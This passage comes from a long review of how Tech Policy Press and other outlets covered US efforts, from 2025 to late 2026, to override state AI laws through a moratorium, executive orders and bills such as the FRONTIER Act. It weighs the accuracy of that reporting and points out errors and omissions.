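Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found a more basic problem. As he read the House text, a state law escaped the ban only if it met three conditions:

1. It removed obstacles to AI, or used AI to streamline things like zoning and licensing.
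2. It put no substantive requirements on AI, unless they came from a general law that treated all technology evenly.
3. It charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable and treated all technology evenly.

The word "and" joined the conditions, so a law had to meet all three. A civil rights law could easily meet the last two but would fail the first, because it doesn't exist to remove obstacles to AI. One House member had told critics to "read the freaking bill", and Venzke's argument relied on its wording.

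Frazier and Thierer list the conditions as if meeting any one were enough, and don't discuss the "and". They do note that courts might read unclear preemption language narrowly. A narrow reading might have saved the general laws, but only after the years of litigation that Brookman predicted. On the podcast, Lima-Strong mentioned the exemption for general laws but not this difficulty.

### Which side the opinion pages carried

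Six of the eight invited comments opposed the moratorium. Only Chilson and Thierer supported it. One opponent, Jake Karr of New York University, conceded that there was "a kernel of legislative wisdom" in the bill, because laws that single out AI often backfire.

*Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) comes closest to defending preemption among the separate opinion pieces. Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of WIRED, would accept a ban on state rules about how companies develop AI, but would let states regulate how people use it. He compares the first kind of rule to telling Ford what cars to build, and the second to setting speed limits. He argues that most state AI laws regulated use, and that the House bill would have blocked nearly all of them.

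Tech Policy Press seems not to have published a separate article defending the House text. This doesn't prove that the editors turned anyone away, since supporters had other places to publish and the outlet openly invited contributions. But its readers heard the case for the moratorium largely from Thierer, whom at least five of its articles quoted or published between May and July.

### The Senate version, the compromise and the vote

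Senate Republicans released their own text on June 5, which made some federal broadband funds conditional on states not enforcing AI laws. On June 21 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision could stay in the budget bill. *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* (Hendrix, 2025) reported the ruling and named five Republican senators with doubts about the provision. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors voting with every Democrat could remove it.

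Hendrix wrote that the Senate text tied $42 billion in broadband money to the moratorium, while Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only a new $500 million fund was at stake. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains both figures. States that refused the terms would lose access to the new $500 million, and states that took any of it would risk their share of the older $42 billion. Hendrix's figure was therefore the amount potentially at risk, but he didn't mention that a state might protect its old money by declining the new.

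At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise to cut the moratorium to five years and add exemptions. According to PBS, critics said it would still have blocked state rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying the language could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, said she had "reneged".

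*US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) appears to be the outlet's only news report on the compromise, and it came out after the deal had failed. Hendrix quotes Blackburn's reasons in full and mentions a shorter moratorium, but not its five-year length. He also misidentifies Blackburn's co-sponsor, Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington, as a Republican, which obscures the fact that the amendment was bipartisan.

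The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* confirms the count and the sponsors. It is a press release from Cantwell's side, so it is official but partisan, and it uses the $42 billion figure without explaining it. It adds that Cantwell had first offered the same amendment with Senator Edward Markey. It doesn't mention the May hearing, the House vote, the five-year compromise or Tillis, so those details come from other sources. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amendment's record, gives the same date and count.

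The 99 to 1 vote overstates opposition to the moratorium. Cruz withdrew the compromise, urged the Senate to remove the provision and voted for removal. Tillis, the one holdout, opposed Trump's entire budget bill. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters gained little by defending a provision that was going to lose. Hendrix reported Cruz's request but didn't explain how it affected the vote, and several people the outlet published that July treated the count as a measure of opinion. The 17 Republican governors who objected, listed in Cantwell's release, are better evidence that opposition crossed party lines.

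In *Five Reasons Why Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium*, Castro (2025) called the vote a major setback for American leadership in AI and asked Congress to try again.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its 28-page AI Action Plan on July 23, one day past the 180-day deadline. *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the outlet's main report, came out the same day. Lima-Strong covered the parts most relevant to Congress and the states:

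- **Deregulation.** White House offices would look for federal rules that hinder AI and get rid of them. The Federal Trade Commission would revisit past investigations and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".
- **State laws.** Agencies with AI-related programs would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would check whether state AI rules interfered with its own work.
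- **Procurement.** A separate executive order told agencies to buy only AI products that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". It gave little detail on how anyone would judge this.
- **Exports.** Another order set up a program to sell allies "full-stack" packages of American hardware, models and software.

Lima-Strong called the funding provision a "soft moratorium", a fair description because the provision relied on federal money, as did the Senate's version of the ban. In the plan, the administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the word.

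The plan called for tighter controls on semiconductor exports while promoting exports to allies. Lima-Strong reported this correctly, whereas Axios described "looser export controls" as a key part of the plan.

The plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Lima-Strong reported that the guide never explicitly mentioned misinformation or climate change, though it called for diverse teams and referred to environmental impact. A week later, *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025), an opinion piece in the outlet by staff of the advocacy group Public Citizen, criticized the removal as if the guide contained all those references.

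Lima-Strong's report is weakest on safety. He wrote that the plan deepened the split with Biden's focus on AI safety, and gave part of one sentence to evaluating models for national security risks. But the plan also backed research into how models work internally, a stronger system for testing them, and better government responses to AI incidents. Bullock counts all of these among the plan's crucial priorities. A reader worried about frontier models would have underestimated how much the plan addressed their concerns.

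The podcast released the next day, *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025), had three guests, all critics of the plan. One was Myers West, who said on air that she had helped organize a rival "People's AI Action Plan." They recorded the episode before Trump signed his three executive orders. In it, Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, attributed the funding conditions on states to an executive order, but none of the three contained them.

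### Whether the plan was legal

On July 31 the outlet published *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (Venzke, 2025) as a "Perspective" piece. Venzke's employer, the ACLU, had already condemned the plan, but his argument is careful. The federal government can attach conditions to grants only if states have clear notice of them and they relate to the purpose of the money. Venzke argued that cutting existing broadband or school funds over a state's AI laws could fail both tests. He also doubted that the FCC could override AI laws, because its authority covers specific technologies such as telephones, radio and cable.

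Venzke acknowledged that the plan was "not a legal document" and that everything depended on how agencies carried it out. An analysis in Just Security raised similar doubts and added that Congress, which controls spending, had never authorized these conditions, whereas under the Senate's moratorium Congress itself would have set the terms. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* quoted another expert who thought that AI-related conditions on new infrastructure funding would probably survive a challenge. Venzke's argument is stronger for money that states already have than for new AI grants with clear terms.

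### Counting the reactions

The day after the plan's release, Prithvi Iyer, then the outlet's program manager, compiled 16 statements in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025). Classified by their overall judgment of the plan, or of the part they address, ten are critical, five are supportive and one is mixed.

| View | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | ACLU, Center for Democracy and Technology, Climate Justice Alliance, Color of Change, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress, Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC, Public Knowledge, Senator Markey |
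| Supportive | 5 | CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet (trade groups); Center for Data Innovation and R Street Institute (think tanks) |
| Mixed | 1 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

A few of these classifications are judgment calls. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology praised the plan's support for open models and for testing, but called it "highly unbalanced" overall, so he counts as critical. Moving him to mixed would make the split nine, five and two. Thierer counts as supportive, although he warned that a later administration could easily undo much of the agenda. Markey's statement is mostly about Republican complaints of bias in technology and barely discusses the plan.

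The list leans critical, but less so than the outlet's 2024 collection on the Senate roadmap, where only two of twenty statements were plainly favorable. Iyer also ordered the statements roughly alphabetically, so critics weren't deliberately placed first. The bigger problem is that the list includes no AI company or Republican official, and Markey is the only elected politician.

The White House made its own collection on the same day. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) has 52 entries, all favorable, from organizations including Amazon, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Chevron and the National Mining Association. Only three people appear in both lists: Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice and Linda Moore of TechNet. Iyer included Omaar's second paragraph, which the White House cut. It said Americans would need to see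 tangible improvements in their daily lives before they supported the plan.

Axios described industry reactions as "glowing", but most of those it quoted had complaints or reservations. Even the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that liked much of the plan, objected that the language of the order on "woke" AI was ambiguous. Axios also quoted Anthropic's call for strict export controls and transparency standards. Iyer mentioned neither the group's objection nor Anthropic's call, though both would have shown that opinion in the industry was divided.

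## November 2025 to December 2026: the order against state laws and the bills in Congress

In May 2025 Lima-Strong had predicted that Republicans would try again if the moratorium on state AI laws failed. On November 18 Tech Policy Press published his report on their new attempt, a plan to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. The AI Now Institute cites his article in urging legislators to keep objecting. AI companies were also preparing for the elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one political committee, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million to oppose state AI rules and back friendly candidates.

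On November 20, the outlet reported that the White House was circulating a draft executive order against state AI laws. The defense bill that Congress passed in December left out the preemption language. President Trump signed his order on December 11.

### What the order tells agencies to do

Trump's December 2025 order, Executive Order 14365, assigned federal officials tasks that could make it harder for states to keep their AI laws. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), published the next day, describes each task.

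| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws, and tie some federal broadband money to states' AI rules |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws |
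| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful outputs |
| White House AI adviser | Draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws |

The FTC's task relies on an unusual theory. The administration argues that if a state makes a developer change an accurate answer to avoid a discriminatory result, the developer is deceiving its users, which federal law already forbids.

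Hendrix wrote vaguely that the broadband money would depend on an evaluation of each state's "regulatory landscape". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) specifies that states with onerous laws would lose "non-deployment" funds, roughly what is left after paying to build networks, which is a smaller threat than losing the construction money.

The exemptions added to the final order limit only what the White House adviser may propose to Congress, so the Justice Department can still sue over a state child safety law. They cover those laws, some data center laws and states' own purchase and use of AI. They are easy to misread in Hendrix's report, which mentions the "carve-out" near the top and explains its limits further down. David Sacks, then the adviser, promised at the signing that the administration wouldn't go after child safety laws,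 but that promise isn't binding.

Unlike the November draft, the signed order lets Commerce also name state laws that help innovation, and it includes a line about the burden on start-ups. The White House removed the draft's references to California and Colorado and its claim that states had introduced over 1,000 AI bills.

Sacks repeated that claim at the signing anyway, saying that over 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures and over 100 had passed. Hendrix called the claim "much repeated but disputed" and didn't test it. Sacks's numbers hold up against a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single federal rulebook. It found that 1,134 state AI bills were introduced in 2025 and 131 were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast.

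The count is still weak evidence of a burden, since only about one in nine bills became law. A start-up has to comply with only some of those 131 laws, and the totals don't show how many regulate AI developers and how many cover something else, such as a state's own use of AI.

### Reactions, and what the agencies did next

Hendrix reported that technology firms and industry-backed groups supported the order, but he quoted none of them. He quoted two opponents, Cody Venzke of the ACLU and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen. Venzke correctly said Congress had rejected the policy "not once, but twice", but he treated a 99 to 1 vote and a quiet omission from a defense bill as the same kind of event.

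*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) includes a wider range of critics, among them Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states", and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who called the order unenforceable. All five articles on its reading list about the order came from Tech Policy Press, including *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* and one by Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

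The same roundup calls the order an "AI moratorium" that left state efforts uncertain. This is a mistake, because every state AI law was still in force after the order.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote on April 1 that two agencies, presumably Commerce and the FTC, had not yet released the documents expected of them, which left states with AI laws "in a holding pattern". Tech Policy Press's March roundup came out the same day, but its section on agencies doesn't mention the delay.

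In July the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies could break federal law by designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs. It suggested that Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability. The proposal looks very much like the statement Trump had ordered the previous December, but Lau and colleagues didn't mention the order when they reported the proposal in the July roundup. Even someone who had followed the outlet's coverage since December could easily have missed the connection.

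States kept legislating in the meantime. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA asked him to veto it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 AI bills on September 30 alone, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The March framework and the June standoff

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, apparently the proposal Trump had asked his adviser for. In it, the White House urged Congress to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with one national standard. States would keep consumer and child protection laws that apply to everyone, zoning power over data centers and rules for their own use of AI. They would lose their laws on algorithmic discrimination, transparency and accountability for high-risk systems, which make up much of what people usually mean by state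 AI regulation. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

*March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) usefully presents the framework alongside rival proposals. Senator Blackburn, who had abandoned the moratorium compromise in 2025, released a discussion draft that combined preemption with child safety rules and a legal duty of care for AI developers. Representative Don Beyer and four other House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December 2025 order. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI rules. On the framework itself, the roundup quotes only critics, although CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, had welcomed it on the day it came out.

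The administration had promised for more than a year to stay out of the industry's way, but it then started to intervene in which models companies could release. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". About two weeks later, the administration imposed binding export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

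*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration imposed and then lifted the controls. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify it. The administration then imposed the controls, and Anthropic cut off public access worldwide because it couldn't screen out foreign users and foreign employees in real time. Commerce let roughly 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30, but kept the right to "reevaluate".

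The June 2 order only asked companies to cooperate, while Biden's 2023 order required them to report their training plans and safety tests. Lau, Frame and Lennett were therefore wrong to write that the June 2 order "exceeded any prior federal intervention in the AI industry", a description that fits the export controls much better.

The episode gave members of Congress in both parties a new argument for legislation. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The White House finished its voluntary review framework in August but reportedly will not publish it. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, however capable they are.

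### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had released their own proposal on June 4, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast with a written introduction, is the outlet's main piece on the draft.

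The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all qualify. They would have to:

- publish a safety framework;
- let independent auditors examine them twice a year;
- report critical incidents to federal regulators.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Employees who reported violations would get protection from retaliation, including double back pay if they lost their jobs. Trahan said the auditors would work inside the companies, and that states could choose to receive their findings and refer violations to prosecutors.

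In exchange, the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens once a model is released, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

Trahan's defense was that she would accept preemption "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard". She told Hendrix that preemption without such a standard is just a moratorium. She argued that a single rule makes sense for building frontier models, where the catastrophic risks come from, but that states should keep control of housing, hiring, health care and credit, where AI systems affect people directly. The expiry date would force Congress to review the law instead of leaving it alone for decades.

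This is a much better case than supporters made for the 2025 moratorium, but it has a gap that Hendrix didn't raise. The federal duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, while the override, as the outlet describes it, covers state laws on AI model development generally. A developer with $400 million in revenue could escape the state rules without having to follow the federal ones. For that company, the draft would be fairly close to the moratorium Trahan says she would never sign, though she said she and Obernolte were still considering the threshold.

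Hendrix also didn't challenge Trahan's claim that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, would get a "tenfold" increase from $15 million to $100 million a year. The increase is less than sevenfold, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. In the transcript, Trahan's sentence about AI and graduate unemployment includes the words "the causal link is proven", but the sentence only makes sense if she said or meant that the link isn't proven.

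### Three state laws on either side of the line

Hendrix asked whether a state responding to an AI companion app that harms minors would have to regulate the company offering the app and leave the model's developer alone. Trahan replied that she wanted state law to work there, but she admitted that drawing a clean line in legislative text is "genuinely difficult" and didn't say where the line was. She asked listeners to point out where the language fails. Applying the draft to three kinds of law gives some idea of where the line falls.

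The draft would probably override state laws that require developers to disclose their training data, such as California's. Choosing and collecting data is part of building a model, so a rule about it looks like regulation of development. A state could reply that the duty to publish arises only when a company releases its model, and that the draft protects rules about release. Courts might well have to decide the question.

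Hiring discrimination law is much safer. In June a federal judge let most of a lawsuit over Workday's AI screening tools go ahead, partly under California's general employment discrimination law. The draft would not affect that kind of case. It should also spare California's new No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers, because the act regulates how employers use AI. It is unclear whether the draft would spare a state law that makes developers test their models for bias before release.

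Companion chatbots fall somewhere between these two. California's Adam's Law, signed in September, requires operators to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits. These requirements cover how a product is run, and Trahan said the draft protects state rules on the design of AI systems as well as on their use. But if a state required companies to train the underlying model not to encourage self-harm, that would be a rule about development, and the draft would probably override it even though the requirement is meant to protect children.

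### Who objected

Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO quickly criticized the preemption language. When Hendrix asked about unions, Trahan mainly pointed to the workforce section. Employers would have to state in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and the Labor Department would set up a research hub on AI and jobs. Those are real concessions to workers, but they don't address the objection to preemption.

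House Democrats who lead a commission on AI went further and said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them was Ted Lieu, who had run an earlier AI task force with Obernolte. Roll Call also reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Others wanted the draft to preempt more state laws. The March framework would have overridden state discrimination and transparency laws that the draft leaves in place. CCIA has argued that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though most of that is tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Hendrix had invited both Obernolte and Trahan, but only Trahan appeared, so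 listeners didn't hear Obernolte, a Republican, explain why he had settled for less preemption than the White House wanted.

On July 23 the two sponsors and the draft's four other House supporters introduced the FRONTIER Act, which seems to be its narrower successor. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only developers training models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure Biden used in 2023. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Although this was the most important House bill on preemption, the July roundup gave it one line in its list of legislation and didn't mention preemption.

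### From the September talks to the midterms

Congress made little progress after that. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

Senators were negotiating a more ambitious bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Biden's order had contained no comparable power. The bill would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published the text, so it was unclear which ones.

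The White House preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the September roundup, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), relying on Politico, reports that the bill would preempt some state laws, including California's frontier safety law, SB 53. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates said this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.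 The roundup covers both the critics' and the company's positions, and it is much more informative about this leaked draft than the July edition was about the bill already before the House.

The midterms then changed what House Democrats had to concede. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. The full text isn't out. The change would remove most of the objections from states and unions, but also most of what the industry wanted from preemption, since a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. It would also create disputes over whether a state law that differs from the federal one is more protective.

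Lau and colleagues wrote in the November roundup that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". They cite an NBC exit poll in which, Hendrix reports, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combines two subjects, so someone angry about a nearby data center counts the same as someone who wants audits of frontier models. A CBS poll that Hendrix cites found majorities across the country against having a data center in their own community. The NBC poll is good evidence that AI mattered to voters but weak evidence of their views on preemption.

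It isn't clear who will lead on AI in the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one because they want to protect their jurisdiction. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer, who hosted nine closed forums on AI in 2023, hasn't taken a position on a joint committee.

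For now, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Any replacement will probably have to satisfy both House Democrats who want states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones and a president who doesn't and can veto the bill. The December 2025 order is still the administration's main tool against the states, but the states are now better able to resist it. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general would have to defend their states' AI laws if the Justice Department sued.
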